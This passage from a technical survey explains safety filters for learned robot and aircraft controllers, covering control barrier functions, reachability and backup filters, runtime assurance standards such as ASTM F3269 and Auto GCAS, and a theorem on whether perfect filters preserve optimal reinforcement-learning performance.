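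These averages cover only five trials, and one of the study's authors, Dimitra Panagou, also helped develop gatekeeper. The robot's advantage depended on long predictions. The filter could follow the policy for up to 10 seconds and the fallback for another 12, so it might need to predict the obstacle's position 22 seconds ahead. Predicting that far ahead is reasonable for a simulated obstacle with known motion, but not for a pedestrian.

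The table compares the designs for the drone coasting at 5 m/s. The predictive and backup filters act ten times a second, so they must intervene up to half a metre earlier than a filter that acts continuously.

| Filter | Work in advance | Work at each step | First intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF, α = 1 | Finding h | Small quadratic program | 7.5 m |
| CBF, α = 10 | Finding h | Small quadratic program | 3.0 m |
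| Reachability with switching | Solving for V on a grid | Looking up V | 2.5 m |
| Predictive, two-second plan | Choosing a small final safe set | Optimising a plan | 3.0 m |
| Backup, braking at 5 m/s² | Designing the fallback | Simulating the fallback | 3.0 m |
| Backup, braking at 3 m/s² | Designing the fallback | Simulating the fallback | 4.7 m |

### Higher-order barrier functions

The function h already contains the braking distance. If an engineer used the distance d alone, the CBF condition could not restrict the command u, because the rate of change of d is −v, which doesn't contain u. The command appears only in the second derivative of d, so control theorists say that d has relative degree two.

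A higher-order CBF applies the condition twice. First define

ψ = ḋ + α₁d = α₁d − v

and then require ψ̇ + α₂ψ ≥ 0. If ψ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, which in turn keeps d non-negative. For the drone, the requirement becomes

u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v

With both constants equal to 2, the values that Rahmadiansah uses, the drone at 4 m and 5 m/s must brake at 4 m/s².

A real quadrotor's commands affect its position through more steps. Motor torques change the rotation rate, which changes the tilt. The tilt directs the thrust and so determines the acceleration, which changes the velocity and then the position. Torques therefore appear only in the fourth derivative of position. Many filters correct only the commanded acceleration, which is the second derivative, and leave a separate controller to produce it. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation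 Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, object that this guarantees safety only for a simplified model, because the drone may not be able to tilt as the filter assumes.

They start with h₀ = ‖p − c‖² − r² for a spherical obstacle with centre c and radius r, and repeat the step

hᵢ = ḣᵢ₋₁ + κᵢhᵢ₋₁

four times. Thrust creates a complication because it already appears in the second derivative, so the fourth also contains its rates of change. Liu and colleagues solve this by treating thrust and its first derivative as part of the drone's state. The filter then chooses the second derivative of thrust together with the three torques. It ran on a drone's onboard computer 250 times a second.

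### When no command satisfies the constraints

The derivation of a higher-order CBF does not account for the limits of the motors. The drone that is 8 m from the wall at 9 m/s can no longer avoid a collision, but with both constants equal to 2, ψ is 7, so the drone appears to be in the safe set. The filter requires braking at 4 m/s², which the drone can do. If the drone brakes only as hard as the filter requires, the required braking exceeds the drone's limit of 5 m/s² after about 0.06 seconds. The quadratic program is then infeasible, which means that no achievable command satisfies its constraints.

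Rahmadiansah varied the acceleration limit of a simulated quadrotor flying past three obstacles. With a limit of 0.75 m/s² or more in each direction, the filter's optimization problem always had a solution and the drone kept its distance. With 0.5 m/s², the problem had no solution at 352 recorded steps. At those steps, the simulation applied the policy's command, clipped to the acceleration limit, and the drone flew through an obstacle. This run had the smallest tracking error of all the filtered runs because the drone did not make the detours needed to avoid the obstacles.

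Thrust can also point in a direction that doesn't help keep drones apart. *Feasibility and Singularity in High-Order Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs* (Yago Nieto and Colombo, 2026) analyses pairs of drones that must keep their distance. If two drones hover side by side, their thrust is vertical while the distance between them is horizontal, so they must tilt before their thrust can increase that distance. A fourth-order condition includes the torques that tilt them, and Yago Nieto and Colombo prove that the filter then always has some influence over the distance, provided the drones produce thrust.

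Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a wall requires the drone to brake at 3 m/s² or more, while another drone close behind requires it to brake at no more than 2 m/s². The drone can meet either constraint alone, but no command satisfies both. Yago Nieto and Colombo measure the conflict by finding the command that maximizes the smallest margin by which any constraint is satisfied. Here that command is to brake at 2.5 m/s², which misses both limits by 0.5 m/s², so the feasibility margin is −0.5. A filter has a solution exactly when this margin is zero or more.

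Checking the margin during flight reveals a conflict but doesn't prevent it. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that engineers can run in advance to certify a whole region of states, but only for linear models with flat constraint boundaries. For other models, engineers can use a barrier function that accounts for the actuator limits, as h does for the wall, or a predictive or backup filter that checks a complete manoeuvre.

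Many filters also use slack variables, which let the solver violate a constraint but penalize the violation. The constraint g ≤ 0 becomes g ≤ ε with ε ≥ 0, and the objective gains the penalty λ₁ε + λ₂ε². The program then always returns a command, provided that only the softened constraints were in conflict. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, in convex problems, a large enough λ₁ makes violations occur only when they are unavoidable.

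If λ₁ is too small, the filter brakes less than the constraint requires, even when the drone can brake harder. For the drone at 4 m and 5 m/s, with α = 1, the constraint requires braking at 3.5 m/s². If the policy proposes to coast, λ₁ = 5 and λ₂ = 0, the solver minimises u² + 5ε and returns braking of only 2.5 m/s². With λ₁ at 7 or more, it returns 3.5 m/s². With only a quadratic penalty, the drone would always brake slightly too little. Slack keeps the program feasible, but the proof of safety doesn't apply when ε is positive.

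### Chattering and deadlock

A filter that switches between the policy and full braking can change the command abruptly. Suppose the policy always accelerates at 5 m/s² and the drone is 3.2 m from the wall, moving at 5 m/s. The filter brakes for four steps, until the speed is 3 m/s. One step of acceleration is then safe again, so the filter allows it, and then the drone must brake until it stops. The command jumps from −5 to +5 m/s² and back within two control steps.

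Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues quantify such behaviour by dividing each change in the command by the length of the time step, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. They also describe a predictive filter that compares several future commands with what the policy is likely to propose:

minimise Σⱼ wⱼ‖π(zⱼ) − uⱼ‖²

where zⱼ is the predicted state j steps ahead and wⱼ is a weight. An ordinary predictive filter considers only the first command, so it postpones corrections until they are unavoidable. The longer sum favours small corrections that begin earlier.

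Chattering can also come from the barrier function itself. In the drone's condition, the command is multiplied by v/a, which approaches zero as the drone stops, so the filter needs a larger change in the command to make the same correction. At 0.05 m/s with α = 10, a measured distance of 1 cm permits an acceleration of 4.75 m/s². If a sensor error changes the measurement to −1 cm, the filter requires braking at 15 m/s².

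*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (2024) tested two remedies for chattering on a real quadrotor. The first modified the safe set, and the quadrotor flew past the problematic states and hovered without chattering. The second replaced the barrier function with five flat constraints that the command always affects. This also removed the chattering but excluded a large part of the original safe set, and the quadrotor briefly left the new one. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) examines the related case in which the command's influence disappears altogether and the filter stops correcting the command.

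Making the smallest correction that keeps a robot safe can also stop it permanently. If the policy flies a drone straight at the centre of a round obstacle, Rahmadiansah's correction points straight back, with no sideways component to take the drone around it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) showed that such resting points can be stable, so a small push may not free the robot.

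Liu and colleagues observed these deadlocks in 39 of 300 simulated flights among 12 to 28 obstacles. The drone reached its goal in the other 261 and never collided. The filter treated the drone as three times its size, which allowed for errors but also narrowed the gaps. The nominal controller was an MPC that ignored obstacles, so a policy that plans around them might get stuck less often.

### Learned filters

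A neural network can approximate the reachability value function when a grid would be too large. DeepReach, the method that Dallas and colleagues build on, writes the value as

V(x, t) = ℓ(x) + (T − t)Π(x, t)

where Π is the network's output. At the final time T, the value automatically equals ℓ. Training picks random states and adjusts the network until the reachability equation nearly holds there. The computer needs a model of the robot but no grid and no examples of correct values.

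Few random states lie near the boundary of the safe set, where accuracy matters most, so Dallas and colleagues add states from trajectories that only just avoid failure. For the drone, such a trajectory ends at the wall with zero speed. Tracing full braking backwards from that point for one second gives a speed of 5 m/s at 2.5 m from the wall, and continuing backwards gives the whole curve d = v²/(2a). The same method works for robots whose boundary nobody can write as a formula. On a racing car with eight state variables, it sped up training and reduced failures, and the resulting filter took about 3 milliseconds per step.

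The network only approximates the value, so the reachability guarantee no longer holds. If the network overestimates h by 30 cm, a switching filter lets the drone coast at 5 m/s until it is 2.2 m from the wall, and the drone then hits the wall at 1.7 m/s despite full braking. Subtracting 30 cm from the network's output would prevent the crash, but the engineer has to know the largest error in advance.

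Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train the filter itself by trial and error. Their filter has the structure of a quadratic program, like a predictive filter for a linear model:

minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0

Here y contains the planned commands and x is the current state. An ordinary filter calculates H, W and b from the model. Yin and colleagues instead learn them by rewarding the filter for avoiding violations and for staying close to the proposed command. The filter runs ten iterations of a standard solver, and these iterations form the layers of a network.

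They compared this filter with a model-based predictive filter and an ordinary neural network on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The controller had to track a moving target while random disturbances pushed its commands towards unsafe values. The command limit was 10. For each average disturbance strength, the table entries give the share of steps with a violation, followed by the total squared change to the commands.

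| Filter | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 5 | Disturbance 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23.3% | 97.3% |
| Model-based predictive | 0%; 0.0009 | 68.1%; 693 | No solution |
| Neural network | 0%; 35.8 | 0%; 1,220 | 0.7%; 2,001 |
| Learned quadratic program | 0%; 0.03 | 0%; 189 | 0%; 767 |

The learned program was the only filter with no violations at any level, and it needed about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations per step than the predictive filter. With weak disturbances, however, the predictive filter changed safe commands even less than the learned program did.

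Surprisingly, at a disturbance of 5, the predictive filter caused more violations than using no filter. Yin and colleagues attribute its failures to a short planning horizon, which let the cart drift into states with no safe plan. The filter also used a linearised model, while the simulated cart was nonlinear. It therefore represents model-based filters poorly, and a longer horizon, a nonlinear model or slack variables might have narrowed the gap.

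The quadratic structure also makes the learned filter easier to verify than an ordinary network. Yin and colleagues formulate a search for a state in the safe set and a proposed command for which the filter's output would take the robot outside the set. If no such pair exists, the filter is safe for every policy. The search is nonconvex, so they suggest a simpler, relaxed problem that gives a bound on the worst case. The filter is proven safe if the robot would stay inside the set even at that bound; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

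The paper does not report a computed certificate for the filters it tested. The proof assumes that the solver runs until it converges, but in training it ran for ten iterations. The proof also requires the matrices A and B of a linear model, xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, so an engineer who trained the filter without knowing the equations of motion would still need them to certify it.

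## Monitors with a trusted backup in aircraft and road vehicles

If engineers cannot certify a learned controller, they can try to make sure that safety does not depend on it. Aerospace engineers call this approach runtime assurance. They instead certify a simple monitor and a fallback controller, which must intervene when the aircraft is in danger and only then.

The approach predates modern reinforcement learning. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the 1998 simplex architecture, in which a simple, dependable controller backs up a more capable one that nobody can fully verify.

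### The case for certifying the monitor

Aviation software has to be very reliable. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody knows how to show that a large neural network fails this rarely by inspecting its parameters. A monitor that compares altitude with a terrain map is much easier to check, however large the network is. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) therefore calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers.

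According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and fallback still need the same level of assurance that the learner's task would otherwise require. If a failure of the task could be catastrophic, they must meet the highest level. The approach saves work only when the monitor and fallback are much simpler than the learner.

Monitors also need trustworthy data. A program can reject a compass reading of 400 degrees, but not a plausible reading that is wrong.

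### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, sets out the architecture for drones. ASTM is a standards organisation. Its term for the uncertified component is the complex function, which may be a learned controller or an off-the-shelf product with no aviation paperwork. The protection works in four steps:

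1. An input manager checks the sensor data for invalid or inconsistent values.
2. A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft, the complex function or both with a trigger threshold.
3. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, a switch disconnects the complex function and connects a recovery function, ASTM's term for a fallback controller.
4. The monitor may return control once the complex function behaves acceptably again.

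The trigger threshold lies inside the predefined bounds. A recovery starts when the vehicle crosses the threshold, and the protection has failed if the vehicle goes on to cross the bounds. The space between them must allow for every delay and for braking. Suppose a drone must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, and the system needs 0.2 seconds to detect a problem and switch controllers. At 5 m/s, the drone travels 1 m in that time and another 2.5 m while braking at 5 m/s², so the threshold must be at least 4 m from the wall.

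ASTM also requires the designer to calculate where the protection works. This coverage is

D = (D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

where each D_R is the set of conditions in which one recovery function works, and each D_M is the set in which one monitor works. At every operating point, the aircraft needs at least one of each.

Suppose a drone has a monitor that works between 10 and 100 m above the ground. Its parachute needs at least 40 m to open, and its emergency landing controller works only below 20 m. The drone is then protected only from 10 to 20 m and from 40 to 100 m. It would lose protection while climbing from the lower band to the upper one, so the designer must add another recovery function or keep the drone in one band.

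The standard recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and steps to prevent rapid switching. It also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. One appendix applies the architecture to a machine-learning autopilot, and another to a neural network that adapts a drone's flight control.

An ASTM standard is not a regulator's approval. In 2021, ASTM expected its practice to provide a way to accept functions that were hard to certify by traditional methods, but noted that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones that contain them. The paper by Nagarajan and colleagues has a co-author who is a software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration, but it describes the work of an industry committee, not the agency's policy.

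The same paper points to a more modest use for monitors under European rules, which base the requirements for some drones on the risk of each mission. A monitor that limits a drone's height, speed or area of operation can reduce that risk without any proof about the learner.

### Ground collision avoidance as a precedent

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter jet at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

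The system repeatedly predicts the path of this recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map plus a safety margin. It takes over when the predicted path would enter that margin, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these.

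Auto GCAS is the worked example in the ASTM standard, with the pilot as the uncertified function. The system contains no machine learning, so its record supports the architecture but provides little evidence of how well a monitor would contain a learned controller. Pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, but a learned controller might do so often, especially early in training. Each mistake would be another chance for a flaw in the monitor to cause a crash.

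The designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Under the first requirement, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation system, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It must also stay inactive during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could be dangerous. Under the second requirement, it must not interrupt a landing, and the pilot can switch it off. These rules leave the aircraft unprotected in some situations, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the order of the requirements as critical to the system's acceptance.

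### Nuisance activations

An unnecessary recovery can be dangerous even if the manoeuvre itself is safe. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would remove its protection in a real emergency.

False alarms are hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one flight in 10,000 is on course to crash into the ground, and the monitor activates wrongly on one safe flight in 1,000. Even if the monitor never misses a real emergency, pilots will experience about ten false activations for every justified one.

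The Auto GCAS developers did not consider an activation unnecessary, or a nuisance, if it came after an alert pilot would have acted. They measured this moment by the time available, which is zero when a recovery started immediately would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they reached their comfort threshold. From the results, the developers set a limit of 1.5 seconds and did not count any recovery that started with less time available as a nuisance.

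The same measure can be used to compare filters for a drone. In the previous section's example of a drone coasting towards a wall, the control barrier function first intervened 1 second before the last possible moment with α = 1, and 0.1 seconds before it with α = 10. But the earlier intervention began with gentle braking, which may disturb the task less than a late emergency stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* therefore also lists the number of activations, the size of the corrections and the size of the safe set as measures for comparing monitors.

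The right balance between protection and false alarms depends on the application. A lift door that reopens unnecessarily delays people by a few seconds, so engineers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing it on a passenger. A fighter pilot may need to fly close to the ground, so Auto GCAS has a second mode with smaller safety margins, which interrupts low flying less but provides less protection.

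### Avoiding other aircraft

A monitor that protects against mid-air collisions also has to predict what another aircraft will do. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes airborne collision avoidance systems that detect nearby aircraft without ground equipment, warn the pilot and recommend a manoeuvre. On commercial aircraft, the pilot carries out the manoeuvre. Auto ACAS, a related system for fighters, chooses among nine manoeuvres and flies the chosen one itself, while the F-16's ground avoidance system has only one.

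The newer ACAS X family includes a version for small drones, ACAS sXu. ACAS X models an encounter as a Markov decision process, and its developers use dynamic programming to compute a table of manoeuvre scores in advance. The model penalises both near collisions and unnecessary alerts, so the scores reflect a trade-off between them.

### Flight tests with a gradual takeover

Auto GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot to the recovery manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues tested a more gradual design, Guardrails, on a modified F-16. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup controller:

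u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup

The weight λ is close to 0 far from a limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe set. The system calculates this set by simulating the backup manoeuvre, which here was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.

Guardrails completed 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. The pilot deliberately flew toward an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and the edge of a restricted area, but the aircraft crossed none of these boundaries. The measured load on the pilot went outside its permitted range of 0.2 to 4 g by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to their simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds to a command. They report a 100 per cent success rate, but a strict count would record these overshoots as violations.

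When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor in the tests, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger takeover would have reduced the oscillation but given the pilot less control. The system also activated relatively far from the floor, which made it more conservative than necessary.

These tests show that a filter can work on a full-size jet despite a simplified model, but 14 test points provide little evidence about rare failures. The tests also involved a human pilot and no learning algorithm.

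### Learned spacecraft docking

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested runtime assurance with learned controllers in simulation. They trained 880 learners on three tasks, using ten random seeds for each combination of methods. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s.

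The monitor enforced a speed limit that fell with distance d:

v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205d

The speed limit is 0.41 m/s at 100 m and still 0.24 m/s at 20 m, so a spacecraft can obey the monitor and arrive slightly too fast to dock, which the study counted as a crash.

Each learner trained with the monitor, and some received a small penalty whenever it intervened. After training, each learner attempted the docking task both with the monitor on and with it off. The table shows the share of successful dockings for one learning algorithm paired with a monitor that switched to a backup controller.

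| Task | Penalty for interventions | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the first row, the learners clearly depended on the monitor. The penalty reduced this dependence in two dimensions but also lowered success with the monitor on. In three dimensions, the penalised learners did well with the monitor on or off. Dependence also varied with the random seed, so an engineer cannot tell from the training method alone whether a particular learner needs its monitor.

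Runtime assurance assumes the monitor stays on, so the third column is the better guide to normal operation. The last column matters if the monitor fails or someone switches it off. A learner that succeeds 92 per cent of the time with a monitor and 34 per cent without one illustrates why ASTM does not want the monitor to compensate for a poor controller.

Hamilton and colleagues also trained learners without a monitor, penalizing them for breaking the constraints. These learners were consistently among the best performers without a monitor, although they could break the constraints during training.

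### Hiding interventions from an adapting controller

A different problem arises when a controller keeps adapting during flight. Suppose it commands a drone's roll rate to increase by 10 degrees per second every second, but the filter allows only 4. The controller may adapt as if the aircraft were responding too weakly and issue an even larger command, which the filter then has to block.

*Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for a simulated fixed-wing drone. A conventional controller provides most of the control, and a learned policy adjusts estimates of the errors in the controller's model. A safety filter keeps the drone within its flight envelope, which limits roll and pitch to 30 degrees and restricts the rotation rates.

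In simplified form, the tracking error e changes according to

ė = −Ke + ν + Δ − v_h

where K contains the conventional controller's gains, ν is the learned correction, Δ is the effect of model errors and v_h is the effect of the filter's change to the command. Raguse and colleagues compare the drone with a reference model that includes the same intervention:

ẋ_m = −Kx_m − v_h

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the error that the learner tries to eliminate, e_m = e − x_m:

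ė_m = −Ke_m + ν + Δ

The term v_h cancels, so the learner corrects for the unknown aerodynamics without counteracting the filter. In the roll example, the reference model's roll acceleration also drops by the 6 degrees per second squared that the filter blocked, so the controller no longer treats that loss as a weak response.

The evidence comes from one representative tracking scenario, in which the simulated drone changed course, altitude and speed. The filter intervened at about 35 and 65 seconds and kept the drone within its limits. Without the hiding mechanism, the learner's estimates grew until they reached their permitted maximum, which Raguse and colleagues warn could destabilise the aircraft. The two versions otherwise had the same design, so the comparison isolates the mechanism's effect well. But one scenario does not show how often the problem arises, or whether the solution works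 in gusts or on a real drone.

### Fail-safe trajectories on the road

A self-driving car can use the same architecture, with an emergency manoeuvre as its fallback. The monitor checks a fail-safe trajectory, which starts with the next part of the policy's plan and ends in a safe state, such as standing still outside the path of traffic. The car follows the plan only if no other road user could be in the same place as the car at the same time along this trajectory. Otherwise, it falls back on the last verified trajectory, as a predictive filter does.

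The difficulty is deciding what other vehicles could do. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car needs half a second to react. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, the rear car needs a gap of 10 m. If the front car could stop instantly, for example by hitting a lorry, the gap must be 35 m. If an oncoming car may swerve into the lane at any moment, no gap is enough. Similarly, in the safety games used to compute shields, an environment that may do anything can force a collision from every state, even if the car is parked.

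Krasowski and colleagues explain that researchers often respond by adopting a weaker aim called legal safety, which does not count a violation as unsafe if another road user causes it and the robot could not have avoided it. They cite 2020 work on autonomous driving by Pek and colleagues as an example. Under legal safety, the monitor only has to consider what other road users may lawfully do, so the car can drive at a normal distance and still have a verified way out.

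This aim is weak because people often break traffic rules in predictable ways. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 10 m ahead of the car. With the same brakes and reaction time, a car needs 19 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 8.5 m from 30 km/h. If the monitor is designed to assume that pedestrians always wait, it can approve 50 km/h, and the car will hit the pedestrian without being at fault under that rule. A study that counts only at-fault collisions would not count this one.

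## Whether a filter lowers the best performance available

A filter that brakes too early slows a robot down, and many researchers regard lost performance as a normal consequence of safety. Elnagdi (2026) argues in *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that shields with hard constraints prevent collisions but hinder exploration, which lowers the learner's rewards. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee and Biswas (2024) attribute the lost performance to conservative fallback controllers that ignore the task.

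Experiments with practical filters often show such losses. Elnagdi trained three simulated robots with an MPC filter, then tested their policy on larger teams. The robots never collided, but the share of goals they reached fell from 99 per cent with three robots to 70 per cent with eight, because they blocked each other until time ran out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports that three shielded learners were always safe on a cart-and-pole task but earned average returns of only 31, 43 and 65. A learner trained with constrained policy optimization earned 152 on the same task and had a 98 per cent probability of staying safe.

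Oh and colleagues dispute the general conclusion, proving that a learner with a perfect filter can match the best safe policy. If so, losses like these must come from the safety constraint itself, conservative filters or imperfect training.

### The safety-critical process and the filtered process

Oh and colleagues describe the task in two ways. The first is a safety-critical Markov decision process, which is an ordinary one with a failure set F. The problem is

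maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to Pr[sₜ ∉ F for all t] = 1

The probability of avoiding failure must be exactly 1, so a policy that crashes once in a million flights does not qualify. Let Ω* be the maximal safe set. The safe actions in a state s are those that cannot take the robot out of it:

A_safe(s) = {a : every possible next state is in Ω*}

The second description is the filtered process, in which every nominal action a passes through a perfect filter φ before execution. The next state is drawn from P(· | s, φ(s, a)). The filter is part of the learner's environment, so when the learner proposes that a drone accelerate near a wall, the drone slows down instead. The reward is r(s, φ(s, a)), which depends only on the executed action and includes no penalty for interventions.

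The theorem makes three claims about learning in the filtered process:

1. The robot never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary processes with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy's return is within ε of the optimum in the filtered process, then running that policy through the filter gives a safe policy within ε of the best safe return.

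For example, if the best safe policy scores 100 and training stops 2 points short of the best score possible with the filter, the robot scores at least 98.

### Why the two optima are equal

The proof of the third claim has five steps:

1. No policy can guarantee safety from a state outside Ω*. If one could, adding the states it visits to Ω* would produce a larger safe set, but Ω* is already the largest. The safe policies are therefore exactly those that always choose from A_safe(s).
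2. A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. The actions that can come out of it are therefore exactly those in A_safe(s).
3. The optimal value of a state is the maximum of r + γE[V(s′)] over the available actions. The safety-critical process takes this maximum over safe actions, and the filtered process takes it over all proposals after filtering. By step 2, both consider the same executed actions, so the two equations are identical.
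4. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the equation has only one solution. Every state in Ω* therefore has the same optimal value in both processes.
5. A policy earns the same return in the filtered process as its executed actions earn on the robot. Any shortfall in one is the same shortfall in the other.

In the grid example from the section on shields, a drone 3 cells from a wall at speed 1 may hold its speed or brake, but not accelerate. Suppose holding is worth 7 points and braking 5. If the filter replaces acceleration with holding, proposing to accelerate, hold or brake is worth 7, 7 or 5 points respectively, so the maximum is still 7. A conservative filter that replaces both acceleration and holding with braking makes all three proposals worth 5, and training cannot recover the other 2 points.

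### What the premises require

The first premise is that someone has computed Ω*. Dynamic programming cannot compute it for systems with more than about six continuous state variables, according to Oh and colleagues, and a full quadrotor model has twelve.

The theorem also requires the filter to block only unsafe actions. A shield can meet this condition in a finite model, but not always if the designer permits a small probability of failure (see the section on shields). The theorem therefore does not apply when an operator would accept one crash in a thousand flights.

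Zero risk is a demanding standard. If gust speeds follow a normal distribution, they have no upper limit, so Ω* may contain no states unless the designer assumes a maximum wind speed.

Every episode must start in Ω*, but a robot that someone has just pushed may already be outside it. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter for this case. When the filter finds no safe action, it chooses the one with the least predicted harm. Each test episode began with a push to a simulated humanoid near an area it must not enter. The filter raised the share of safe episodes from 22 to 85 per cent, but the average return fell from 123 to 80 because the robot let itself fall away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance.

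The dynamics and the filter must also stay the same. If engineers refine the filter during training, each update slightly changes the problem the learner has to solve. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shield updates temporarily lowered performance in three of the test environments.

Finally, training has to converge. Oh and colleagues carry over existing convergence proofs, such as the one for Q-learning with a table of values, but only if the algorithm's usual conditions, including enough exploration, still hold under the filter. Large neural networks generally have no such proof. The theorem also describes what training converges to in the limit, so a filter could preserve the optimum and still make it harder to find, as the next section discusses.

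### A test against a known optimum

The theorem compares a filtered learner with the best safe policy, not with the unconstrained optimum, which may earn more reward by breaking the constraints. A fair test therefore needs a problem whose best safe policy is known.

Zhang and colleagues simulate a vehicle that moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay between positions −1 and 1. The reward is highest at −2 and 2, so seeking reward constantly draws the vehicle towards a violation. The best safe controller can be calculated exactly.

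| Controller | Average return | Safe episodes, from safe starts |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated | −219.37 | 100% |
| Learner with an exact barrier function | −219.40 | 100% |
| Learner with a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| Learner with a simplified barrier, α = 0.5 | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Learner with a simplified barrier, α = 3 | −187.46 | 0% |

With the exact barrier function, the learner came within 0.03 points of the best safe controller, as the theorem predicts. With the learned filter, it fell a little over 1 point short. Zhang and colleagues note that the theorem does not guarantee this result, because their filter only approximates a perfect one.

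The simplified barrier ignores the limit on acceleration. In its basic form, such a barrier caps the speed at α times the distance to the boundary. At a distance of 1, α = 0.5 caps the speed at 0.5, although a vehicle that can decelerate at 1 could stop in time from a speed of 1.4. This conservatism lowered the return by 22 points. With α = 3, the cap at the same distance is 3, which is too fast for the vehicle to stop in time. The learner trained with α = 3 earned more than the best safe controller only because it violated the constraint in every episode.

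The problem has just two state variables, so its results are weak evidence about more complicated robots. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints walking near protected areas, the learned filter raised the share of safe episodes from 80.4 to 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. Nobody knows the best safe return for this robot, so the 3 per cent loss could come from the constraint, the filter or the training.

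### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem with the Car robot in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The robot has two driven wheels and a free-rolling third. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing the wall.

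A perfect filter was out of reach, because the car's observations contain 72 numbers in one task and 40 in the other. Oh and colleagues instead trained a fallback policy and a neural network that estimates the safety value from the section on continuous filters. They built two filters from these:

- The value-based filter accepts or rejects an action according to the network's estimate.
- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car slows almost to a stop without a violation.

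The task policies used with both filters were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. The baselines were CPO and unfiltered SAC. Each method was trained five times with different random seeds, and the main comparison covered 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

The rollout filter allowed no violations during training in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, because its estimates contained errors, but fewer than either baseline. Unfiltered SAC had the most violations on Circle and CPO the most on Goal.

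On Goal, both filtered learners finished with about the same return as unfiltered SAC. CPO was well behind after 100,000 steps but eventually caught up. On Circle, the learner with the rollout filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than all the others, even after CPO had trained to convergence. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter removed the fast, unsafe driving that would otherwise have filled much of the training data.

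These results show that a filter need not reduce the return a learner reaches in practice. Nobody calculated the best safe return for these tasks, so the filtered learners may have fallen short of it. Unfiltered SAC was also partly constrained, because ending its episodes at the first violation acted as an implicit penalty.

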